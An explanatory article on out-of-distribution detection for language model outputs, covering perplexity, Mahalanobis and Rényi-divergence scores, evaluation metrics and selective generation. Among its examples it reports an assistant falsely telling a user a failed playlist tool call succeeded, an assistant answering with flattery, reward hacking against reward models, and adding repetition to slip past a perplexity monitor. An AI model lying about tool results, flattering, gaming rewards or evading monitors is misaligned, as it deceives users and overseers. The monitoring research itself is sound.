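# Out-of-distribution detection on language model outputs

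## What it means for an output to be unlike a checker's training data

Out-of-distribution detection is a family of statistical methods that measure how far a piece of data departs from a chosen set of examples. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which could be given a photograph of something they had no label for. Applied to language models, the same methods score how unfamiliar each output is. The system around the model can use that score to withhold the output, lower its rating or pass it to a person.

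A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model whose outputs are being judged is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A checker is anything that judges those outputs, and it is often a learned model too. A reward model is a checker that learns from human preferences between responses and gives each response a single score for quality. A guard model is a checker that labels a conversation as safe or unsafe. Both learn from examples, and neither is guaranteed to be accurate on text unlike those examples.

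*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asks an assistant to create a playlist called "Gym Beats" with three songs. The assistant calls a playlist tool, the tool returns an error, and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. Suppose a guard model's training data included many tool calls, all of them successful and labelled safe. The rule "tool calls are safe" fits every one of those examples, so the guard model passes the false reply. A detector of unfamiliar text could in principle flag the conversation, because the training data never contained an error message followed by a claim of success. In practice, the guard model that Feng and colleagues trained caught only 0.6% of such conversations, and only 2.7% with a detector added.

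Reward models differ from guard models because the policy is trained to raise their scores. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the reward model's score as a proxy that at best correlates with how good a chatbot is. If training optimizes the proxy for long enough, the score keeps rising while the chatbot's real usefulness starts to fall. Raising the score without raising the quality is usually called reward hacking. A guard model receives strange text when somebody happens to produce it, whereas training against a reward model rewards any strange text that scores too high, so the policy produces more of it.

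### A score, a threshold and an action

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector starts with a reference set, the examples that define what counts as familiar. This is usually the checker's own training data, or the safe part of it. The detector uses the reference set to give each text an OOD score, which is meant to be higher the less the text resembles those examples. Text that scores below a threshold counts as in-distribution (ID), and text that scores above it counts as OOD.

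Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give the formal version. A text x is OOD if

p_ID(x) < ε,

where p_ID is the probability distribution that generates familiar texts and ε is a cut-off. Nobody can write down p_ID for text, so a detector puts a score s(x) in its place and flags x when s(x) exceeds some threshold t. The score need not be a probability. Ideally it ranks texts in the same order as p_ID would, with the rarest at the top. (Many papers flip the sign, so that a high score means familiar. Only the direction of the inequality changes.)

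Deciding what to do with a flagged output is separate from detecting it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) suggests hiding the generated text or switching the feature off. A monitoring system can block the reply or report the conversation to the developer for review. During training, the natural response is to lower the reward.

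The score can be calculated in several ways. Perplexity and likelihood measure how well a language model predicts the text, token by token. Distance scores, of which the Mahalanobis distance is the best known, measure how far a text's embedding, the vector that represents it inside a model, lies from the embeddings of the reference set. Energy scores use the raw numbers a model outputs before they are converted into probabilities, and large numbers suggest that the text is familiar. Density estimators are separate models that estimate how common a given point is in the reference set.

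None of these measures p_ID directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores from a classifier don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether the input's embeddings are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to assign. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance rated a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A guard model is a classifier with two labels, so the objection also applies to distances computed from its embeddings. It applies less to a language model's perplexity, which does not depend on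 a set of labels, though Li and colleagues find separate faults in generative models.

### Unlike what, and how unlike

An output can only be unfamiliar relative to a reference dataset. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) observe in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training examples are unambiguously in distribution. For other data, benchmark designers stipulate that a held-out part of the reference dataset is familiar and some other dataset is unfamiliar.

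Most checkers are trained in two stages, which complicates the question of what counts as their training data. A developer takes a language model already trained on a large amount of general text (pretraining) and trains it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples (fine-tuning). Feng and colleagues concede that some of their test failures are not new relative to the pretraining data, but argue that this matters little because a guard model learns which behaviour is acceptable from fine-tuning. That seems right for the playlist case, since a model can process a million error messages in pretraining without learning how to label a false report about one. The fine-tuning data is therefore the sensible reference set for most purposes.

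The unfamiliar part of a conversation can be the prompt or the response. Some of Feng and colleagues' test conversations have unfamiliar prompts, such as a request to sabotage an aeroplane's navigation system written in a letter-substitution cipher. Others pair an ordinary prompt with an unfamiliar response. In one, a user asks whether spark plugs need calibrating before installation, and the assistant responds with effusive praise for the user's sharp mind. A detector that scores only prompts would miss this. Ren and colleagues therefore score the input and output separately, although both are often unusual at the same time. Their summarising model, fine-tuned on BBC articles, sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

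Distance matters as well. Researchers speak of near OOD, meaning text that differs from the reference set but resembles it in some way, and far OOD, meaning text that differs more plainly. For Ren and colleagues' BBC summariser, articles from other news publishers are near and chat dialogues are far. The boundary moves from paper to paper:

- *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reserves "near" for unseen classes within the same domain, for example banking requests of a type missing from the reference set, and "far" for a different dataset altogether.
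- *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) starts from news stories. It counts tweets as near and hotel reviews as far, and puts text in other languages into a third group.
- *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) has four grades, the last of which is gibberish.

A good result on far OOD therefore says little until one knows what the authors put there.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish background shifts from semantic shifts. In a background shift, the topic or style changes but the cues that decide the label don't, as when a classifier of film reviews receives book reviews. In a semantic shift, the cues themselves change, typically because a new class appears. They compared perplexity with a classifier's confidence in its own label as ways to detect these shifts. Perplexity was the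 better detector on nearly every background shift but the worse one on both semantic shifts they built from real data. In one test, they took five news categories as the reference set and the remaining categories as OOD. Given one story from each set, perplexity ranked the OOD story as stranger 60% of the time, and low confidence did so 79% of the time. A safe conversation translated into another language is mostly a background shift. The false playlist report looks more like a semantic shift, so perplexity may not catch it.

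### New, misjudged, bad or machine-written

A flag means that the text is new relative to the reference set, as far as the score can measure. It does not by itself show that the checker has misjudged the text, that the text is bad, or that a machine wrote it.

Detection rates did not show which of two classifiers tested by Arora and colleagues would lose accuracy on new data. The first was a sentiment classifier trained on short film reviews and tested on Yelp reviews of businesses. When a Yelp review was paired with a film review, the Yelp review had the higher perplexity in 98.7% of pairs, so detection was close to perfect. Yet the classifier was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. The second classifier was trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested on a different collection of sentence pairs. Detection was slightly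 weaker, at 94.6%, but accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%.

Checkers also make mistakes on familiar text. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector for image classifiers by telling it which images were OOD, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would have stopped. When the OOD images came from classes outside the classifier's labels, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments, because those errors fell on ordinary images. When they were blurred, brightened or maliciously altered, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should grade a detector on the errors it catches. That is good advice where correct labels exist, but for open-ended text someone first has to decide what the checker should have said, which is one reason researchers still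 commonly test for novelty instead.

An output can also be unlike the training data without being harmful. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. Their guard model alone flagged none of them, but combined with a Mahalanobis detector it flagged 98.4%. Conversely, a harmful reply may look familiar if the reference set contains others like it. Some developers fit the detector only to safe conversations, which makes known harms look somewhat more unusual, but the score still doesn't measure harm.

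The score does not measure quality either. When articles resembled the summariser's training data, one of Ren and colleagues' embedding scores barely correlated with human ratings of the summaries (rank correlation 0.053, where 1 is full agreement). The correlation rose to 0.385 when they mixed in unfamiliar documents. This is probably because unfamiliar documents tend to get worse summaries, so the score separates good summaries from bad mainly by separating one source from another.

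Whether machine-written text counts as out-of-distribution depends on the reference set. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats machine-written text as the familiar class, on the grounds that it forms a compact cluster while human writing is more spread out. A flag from its detector means that a person probably wrote the text. When the text being checked is a policy's output, a machine wrote all of it, whether or not the detector flags it.

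### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD text has a higher score than a randomly chosen ID text. *In or Out?* (2023) specifies that ties count as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank ID texts above OOD texts.

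A hypothetical detector scores 90 of 100 OOD texts above every ID text, and the scores of the other 10 are distributed exactly like those of ID texts. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to pick one, generally one that raises few false alarms. Feng and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that only 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceed it, and report recall, the share of bad conversations that exceed it. At that setting, the invented detector catches 90.1 of its 100 texts. Another detector with the same AUROC could do far worse. If its ID and OOD scores form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means the peaks are about 2.33 standard deviations apart. The threshold that passes 99% of ID texts then falls on the OOD peak, so recall is 50%.

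Many papers instead report a "false positive rate at 95%", or FPR95, which has two meanings. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar inputs, and reports the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Hofmann and colleagues do the same. Arora and colleagues fix the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the OOD texts, and report the share of familiar texts it wrongly flags. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found papers that cite one another and switch between the two conventions without explanation.

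The two conventions can give very different FPR95 values for the same detector. When the invented detector accepts 95% of familiar texts, it also accepts 9.5 of the 100 OOD texts, so its FPR95 is 9.5%. Under the other convention, it must catch 95 of the OOD texts, including half of the 10 that look familiar. That means flagging half of all familiar texts too, so its FPR95 is 50%.

Even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise more false flags than true ones when bad outputs are rare. Suppose a policy produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and the detector has a 1% false positive rate and 50% recall. It flags 50 of the bad outputs and 99 of the 9,900 others, so only about one in three flagged outputs is bad. It misses the other 50 bad outputs. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs are bad, the reviewer gets 5 true flags and about 100 false ones.

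The 1% false-positive rate also holds only for text like that used to set the threshold. If 200 of the 10,000 conversations were harmless ones in Swahili, and the 100 bad outputs stayed the same, the 98.4% rate from Feng and colleagues' test would add about 197 false flags. The share of the reviewer's flags that are correct would then drop to roughly one in seven.

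## Summaries and translations: perplexity compared with distance between embeddings

Most early detectors for text were built for classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. Ren and colleagues were among the first to look for a score that works on text a model has written, and later studies still reuse their datasets and formulas. They tested a summariser and an English-to-French translator, both specialised models much smaller than current chatbots. Each had a known training set, so it was fairly clear what counted as familiar. They mainly compared the probability a model gives to its own output with the position of that output's embedding.

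### Perplexity

A summariser gives every token a probability that depends on the article and on the tokens written so far. For an input x and an output y of T tokens,

perplexity(y) = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x) ),

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. Suppose an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product, the likelihood, is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, as though the model had picked from four equally likely tokens each time. The averaging matters because a likelihood shrinks with every extra token, so without it long outputs would nearly always look strange.

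Perplexity takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes token probabilities as it generates text. It also needs no separate reference set, because training has already shaped those probabilities. The hope is that unfamiliar material leaves no next token clearly more likely than the rest, which would raise the perplexity.

### Mahalanobis distance

A distance score ignores those probabilities and uses the model's internal vectors. Both of Ren and colleagues' models have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. To score an output, they take the decoder's final-layer vector for each output token, g_1 to g_T, and average them into one embedding:

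w = (1/T) × Σ g_t.

They do the same for a large sample of reference outputs, which for the summariser are the summaries that people wrote for the training articles. From these embeddings they calculate a mean, μ, and a covariance matrix, C, which records how much the embeddings vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The score of a new output is

MD(w) = (w − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (w − μ).

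Strictly, this is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, but squaring does not change the ranking.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of C. The mean is (0, 0), and the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 0.25. The formula divides each squared coordinate by its variance and adds the results. The point (3, 0) scores 3²/4 = 2.25. The point (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean but scores 1.5²/0.25 = 9, because few reference embeddings lie that far from the mean in that direction.

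The score also depends on correlation. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the reference points lie close to a diagonal line. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean, but (1, 1) is on that line and scores about 1.05, while (1, −1) is off it and scores 20.

If the reference embeddings follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, half of MD(w) equals the negative log of the density at w, up to an additive constant, so ranking outputs by distance is the same as ranking their embeddings by rarity. The same calculation can be applied to the encoder's vectors to score the input before the model generates any output.

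### Subtracting what text has in common

An embedding can be far from the mean for reasons that have little to do with the training set, because some features vary widely in all text. Relative Mahalanobis distance therefore subtracts the distance to a second, much broader collection:

RMD(w) = MD(w) − MD₀(w),

where MD₀ uses the mean and covariance of the background collection. A negative score suggests that the output belongs with the reference set, and a positive one that it belongs with text in general.

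To continue the example with variances 4 and 0.25, suppose the background also has its mean at (0, 0) but has variances 4 and 9. The points (6, 0) and (0, 1.5) both have a plain distance of 9. Their background distances are 9 and 0.25, so their relative distances are 0 and 8.75. Background text varies as much along the horizontal coordinate as reference text does, so a large value there is no evidence of a foreign source. However, the subtraction also hides the fact that (6, 0) is three standard deviations from the mean in both collections.

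For the summariser, the background data came from C4, a large collection of English web pages. Ren and colleagues fitted the background to summaries that their model wrote for those pages, so they did not need human summaries. They also expected the model's mistakes on unfamiliar pages to make the background differ more from the good summaries in the reference set.

Another way to get an OOD score is to train a classifier to tell two collections of embeddings apart. Ren and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each coordinate of an embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. Their score is this sum, which is the log-odds that the embedding comes from the background.

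The classifier and the relative distance are closely related. If both collections are Gaussian and the same size, the true log-odds equal half the relative distance plus a constant. If they also share a covariance matrix, the squared terms cancel and leave a weighted sum of the coordinates, the form that logistic regression fits. Relative distance allows the covariances to differ, so its boundary between familiar and unfamiliar can curve. The classifier's boundary is flat, but the classifier does not require either collection to be Gaussian.

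### Detection on summaries

The summariser was PEGASUS, a pretrained model that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with short summaries, typically of one sentence. They used 10,000 examples from XSum to fit the reference embeddings and 10,000 from C4 for the background. The model then summarised held-out BBC articles and texts from five other datasets. CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom contain news from other publishers, Reddit TIFU contains personal stories, and ForumSum and SAMSum contain conversations. The AUROCs for telling the summaries of each dataset from the BBC ones were:

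| Score on the summary | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Perplexity did reasonably well on the stories and conversations. On CNN/DailyMail, summaries of the unfamiliar articles tended to be more predictable than summaries of the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. The next section explains why. Ren and colleagues also generated ten outputs per article, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and averaged the perplexities. This took more computation but raised the AUROC only to 0.497.

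Scoring the summary also worked better than scoring the article. On CNN/DailyMail, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944 on the summaries but only 0.651 on the articles. Ren and colleagues suggest that a summariser's failures, such as repetition or irrelevant sentences, look very unlike the reference summaries, so the difference is easier to detect in the output.

The figure for plain Mahalanobis distance may be unreliable. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the CNN/DailyMail test in 2026 and got similar results for perplexity (0.417), relative distance (0.934) and the classifier (0.985), but only 0.627 for the plain distance. This strengthens the case for using a background collection.

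However, that comparison is not entirely even, because perplexity and plain distance use no examples from outside the training domain, while the relative distance and the classifier use thousands of web pages as examples of unfamiliar text. Those pages came from C4 rather than the test datasets, but C4 is broad enough to contain news, stories and discussions.

### Detection on translations, and the legal text

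The translation model was trained on WMT15, a collection of English sentences with French translations. Ren and colleagues took 100,000 sentence pairs from it as the reference set and another 100,000 from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text, as the background. They tested on nine other sources, including news, medical documents, film subtitles, the Koran and noisy Reddit comments.

Perplexity did poorly, with AUROCs from 0.343 to 0.657 across the nine. Relative Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.786 and 0.959 on all but the legal text. The choice of background data made little difference to most of these results. For instance, replacing ParaCrawl sentences with sentences from C4 raised the AUROC on the Reddit comments from 0.922 to 0.947.

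Perplexity may do poorly on translations only with the translation model that Ren and colleagues used. Hofmann and colleagues trained a model of the same basic design on WMT15, for far fewer steps, and perplexity scored 0.913 on a set of computing text where Ren and colleagues had measured 0.343.

None of the scores detected the legal text as out-of-distribution. The output AUROCs were 0.392 for perplexity, 0.482 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.355 for relative distance and 0.507 for the classifier. In nearly two-thirds of pairs, the legal translation had a lower relative distance than the translation of a held-out WMT15 sentence, meaning it was scored as more in-distribution.

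To look for an explanation, Ren and colleagues measured what share of the distinct words in a sample of each test set also appeared in a sample of the training data. The legal text had the highest overlap, at 48.8%, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from WMT15 and 32.6% for the Koran. On a combined measure that also covers sequences of two, three and four words, the legal text ranked second, behind the held-out sentences. They say only that this might contribute to the low AUROCs, and word overlap is a crude measure of similarity.

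The translator also handled the legal text best. The legal translations scored 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for the held-out sentences and 0.491 for the Koran. A system would therefore have been right to let the legal translations through. The problem seems to be more that the benchmark labels this text as unfamiliar than that the detectors missed it.

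### When familiar text forms several clusters

Both Mahalanobis scores summarise a collection by a single mean and covariance. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) object that this suits text generation poorly because the embeddings form several clusters. Developers of classifiers usually avoid this problem by fitting a separate mean for each label, but translation models and chatbots have no such labels.

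Suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional, and half of the familiar ones lie around −5 and half around +5, each group with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26. An output in the middle of either group scores 25/26, or about 0.96. An output at 0, where there is almost no familiar text, scores 0 and so looks more typical than the familiar text.

The evidence that real embeddings behave this way is limited. Darrin and colleagues show two-dimensional projections of sentence embeddings with several visible groups. But those embeddings come from the encoder of a translation model, so they represent the input sentences rather than the translations. Their tests of Mahalanobis distance also use encoder embeddings.

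Their alternative, Rainproof, does not need embeddings at all. It uses the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token, not only to the token it chose, so it could work on a model whose internal vectors are out of reach. One version needs no reference set. At each step it measures how far the distribution p over the next token is from a uniform distribution u, in which every token is equally likely, using the Rényi divergence:

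D_α(p ‖ u) = (1/(α − 1)) × log Σ p_i^α u_i^{1−α}.

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and a smaller α gives more influence to improbable tokens. The result is 0 when p is uniform, and the log of the vocabulary size when one token has all the probability. The score is this result averaged over the output.

Darrin and colleagues define the score so that a high value marks an output as OOD, which means very concentrated predictions count as strange. This is roughly the opposite of the assumption behind using perplexity. Their definition may suit some of their test cases, because a Spanish-to-English translator given Catalan sentences often copied them unchanged, and copying could well be highly predictable.

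The other version of Rainproof compares each output with a reference set. It averages the next-token distributions across the output to get one distribution for the whole text, and does the same for each reference example. The score is the divergence between the output's distribution and the closest reference distribution. The reference examples can form several clusters without hurting detection, because a familiar output only has to be near one example.

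Darrin and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of change in input. When translation models were given a language they had not learned, the version without a reference set did best, with an AUROC of 0.95, followed by Mahalanobis distance at 0.92 and the closest-match version at 0.88. When translation models were moved from everyday sentences to medical or parliamentary ones, the closest-match version scored 0.86 and Mahalanobis distance 0.78. When a customer-service chatbot was given other types of conversation, the closest-match version scored 0.86 and Mahalanobis distance 0.84. The single Gaussian used in Mahalanobis distance therefore hurt detection in some tests, but not severely.

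They did not test relative distance or the logistic classifier, and the objection still partly applies to both. Relative distance cancels variation that the reference and background collections share, which may include some of the clustering. However, it still fits one Gaussian to each collection, so text in a gap between two familiar clusters can still be scored as familiar. The classifier doesn't depend on an assumption about clusters, but a flat boundary cannot separate two groups from background text that lies between them. Separating the collections is usually easier in hundreds of dimensions, and the results on summaries suggest that the boundary separated them well enough.

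Ren and colleagues also tried a score that can handle clusters, the distance from an output to its 1,000th-nearest neighbour in the reference set. On CNN/DailyMail summaries it reached 0.860, below all three of their main embedding scores, so clustering was probably not the main obstacle there.

### Deciding which outputs to show

Rejecting every unfamiliar output would discard much acceptable text, as the legal translations show. Ren and colleagues therefore also studied selective generation, in which a system shows an output only if it predicts the quality is high enough. A score is useful for this if it gives bad outputs higher scores than good ones, wherever they come from.

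To measure quality, crowdworkers rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. Three people rated each summary, and Ren and colleagues took the median. They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between each score and the ratings. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of summaries that the score and the raters put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The signs below are set so that a positive number means the score picks out bad summaries:

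| Score on the summary | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Classifier | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Perplexity and relative distance combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

Perplexity is a fair guide to summary quality on the kind of text the summariser knows, but close to useless on text that is very different. On familiar BBC articles, its correlation with quality is 0.256, which corresponds to ordering about 63% of pairs correctly. On the SAMSum dialogues, the correlation falls to 0.068, or about 53% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 100 summaries.

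Relative distance shows the reverse pattern. This embedding score barely tracked quality on familiar articles, but its correlation with quality is 0.314 within SAMSum, an unfamiliar source. It therefore helps rank summaries within an unfamiliar source as well as distinguish one source from another.

Since the two scores are useful in different places, Ren and colleagues combined them. They converted each to a percentile rank and added the ranks, so an output at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance scores 120. When they discarded outputs from the highest sum down, they removed the Reddit and SAMSum summaries first, and nearly all the BBC and CNN/DailyMail summaries remained until about 30% of the outputs had been discarded. The CNN/DailyMail summaries with the highest sums included examples of the "All images are copyrighted" failure, which the raters had given the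 lowest possible mark.

The classifier was the best detector of CNN/DailyMail summaries, but it was the worst of the four scores at predicting quality across all the datasets. Raters gave those summaries an average of 0.624 of the maximum rating, close to the 0.698 for BBC summaries and well above the 0.376 for SAMSum. The classifier gave news from other publishers much the same scores as dialogues, so filtering by its scores would discard acceptable summaries along with bad ones. Relative distance placed the other news between the BBC articles and the dialogues, which matches the ratings better.

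Darrin and colleagues found a similar mismatch in translation. They set each detector to reject about 20% of familiar outputs, then measured the average BLEU score of everything it accepted. BLEU measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Filtering by likelihood raised the average by 7.2 points, compared with 6.7 for Rainproof without a reference set and 2.2 for Mahalanobis distance. But likelihood was by far the weakest of the three at detecting unfamiliar languages, with an AUROC of 0.78.

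Distances between averaged embeddings have done poorly at selective generation on newer models. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tested two general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, on eleven datasets of questions and summaries. Both plain and relative Mahalanobis distance mostly did no better than rejecting answers at random. This only partly contradicts the earlier results, because the reference examples and the test questions came from the same task, and relative distance had also been a poor guide to quality on familiar BBC articles.

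Averaging the distances of individual tokens worked better on every dataset except SAMSum, where the methods were about equal. It worked best when the reference set held only tokens from answers that had passed a correctness check. On two of the question sets, this selection raised the result by 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. It also means that the score measures distance to correct answers rather than to familiar ones.

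Vazhentsev and colleagues then trained a regression to predict quality from the token distances at every layer and the probability of the whole answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 0.353 when trained on examples from the same dataset but 0.122 when trained on other datasets. The answer's probability, which needs no training, scored 0.277. Another way of combining the same inputs scored 0.283 when trained on other datasets, barely better than the probability alone.

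## Why an unfamiliar text can get a high likelihood

Perplexity ranked the summaries of unfamiliar CNN articles as slightly more familiar than summaries of BBC articles. Researchers had already seen much larger reversals with images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, an image generator, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and then used it to score photographs of house numbers. They measured bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the likelihood of a typical house number was about 2^3,300 times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 picture.

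The effect ran in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures. Two other kinds of image generator showed the same effect as Glow, and Choi, Jang and Alemi independently found the same reversal in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018). Yet a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it gives house numbers a high likelihood.

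Ren, Liu and colleagues found a related failure in genomes (*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2019). They trained a model to predict the next letter in 250-letter stretches of DNA from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011. When they used the model's likelihood to distinguish these from classes discovered after 2016, the AUROC was 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of letters that were G or C, which varies widely between bacteria and is little help in identifying the class. In a test on images of clothing and handwritten digits, the share of blank pixels had a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood. Digits have large blank margins, and a model trained on clothing gave the digit the higher likelihood in about 91% of pairs of one digit and one clothing image.

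### Plain, repetitive and machine-written text

Ren and colleagues suggest that text also has a background, made up of very common words, and a foreground of words that carry the subject. They did not test this, but an example shows how the background could dominate the likelihood. Suppose 80% of the tokens in a familiar text are easy, with a probability of 0.5 each, and the other 20% are content words with a probability of 0.01 each. The text's perplexity is 4.37. An unfamiliar text has content words that are ten times less probable, at 0.001, but it is written more plainly, so they make up only 10% of its tokens. Its perplexity is 3.72, so a detector that uses perplexity would rank it as more familiar than the first text.

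Real sentences show the same bias towards plainness. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexities of several machine-written continuations. A repetitive continuation and a correct but very simple one had the lowest perplexities. Subordinate clauses and a richer vocabulary raised the perplexity, and a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

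Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model can predict the next token by copying what came earlier. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), ordinary web text has a perplexity of 25.4 under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, while noise scores far higher and highly repetitive text far lower. A set of repeated texts in *Open CDLM* (2026) has a perplexity of 4.14 under a larger version of GPT-2. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity for output in which the model had fallen into a loop.

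In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues tested perplexity as a detector on altered sentence pairs, using a collection of sentence pairs as the reference set. When the second sentence of each pair ended with the words "and true is true", the AUROC was 0.424. When the first sentence ended with those words repeated five times, it fell to 0.196. It was 0.045 for pairs in which the second sentence mostly repeated the first, with a word changed to its opposite. Someone could therefore get a strange text past such a detector by adding repetition.

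The way a model picks its words also affects likelihood. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial outputs at each step and extends them. Wang, Liu and Liu (2020), in *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation*, found that beam-search replies clustered at low perplexities, while human replies were spread widely, with a long tail of high values. They trace this to the requirement that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. After "Mr", many surnames are plausible, so each gets a small share of the probability. A reply that avoids such open choices gets a higher likelihood, even if it is dull.

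A generic sentence can get a high likelihood even when it doesn't fit the conversation. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model replied "What do you do for a living?" to somebody talking about a turtle and two cats. That reply has a perplexity of only 12.22 under GPT-2. Wang and colleagues also ranked each human reply among 50 generic sentences, from most to least likely under their dialogue model. The human reply came 44.7th on average, while a random order would have put it 26th.

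Chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which avoids the worst of this, but their prose still tends to be more predictable than human prose. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured the perplexity of personal narratives under GPT-2 before and after three models rewrote them. The average fell from 22.8 to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the reference set is human writing, a policy's outputs may therefore look familiar simply because a machine wrote them.

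These causes probably explain the CNN result too. Some of the summariser's failures were stock sentences such as "All images are copyrighted", which contain none of the hard-to-predict names and facts that fill a good summary of a BBC news story.

### The likeliest sequence is not a typical one

A model can match its data exactly and still give its highest likelihood to something abnormal. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, with a probability of 0.9^1,000, or about 10^−46. Any particular sequence with 100 tails has a probability of only about 10^−141. Yet about 97% of runs have between 80 and 120 tails, and a run with no tails is too improbable to expect. Runs with about 100 tails are typical because there are so many of them. About 10^140 sequences have exactly 100 tails, which more than offsets the low probability of each, while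 only one sequence is all heads.

The perplexity per toss is 1/0.9, or 1.11, for all heads. For a run with 100 tails it is

exp( −0.9 × log 0.9 − 0.1 × log 0.1 ) ≈ 1.38.

A test that flags only high perplexity would accept the all-heads run as exceptionally familiar, even though the run is strong evidence that somebody switched the coin.

The sum inside the brackets is the entropy of the coin, the average of −log p over its own tosses. Information theorists use entropy to define a typical set. For N independent draws from a distribution p with entropy H, a sequence is typical if

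| −(1/N) × Σ log p(x_n) − H | ≤ ε

for some small ε. When N is large, nearly every sequence that p generates is typical. In the coin example, sequences with 80 to 120 tails have perplexities between about 1.32 and 1.45. The all-heads sequence lies outside that range, on the low side.

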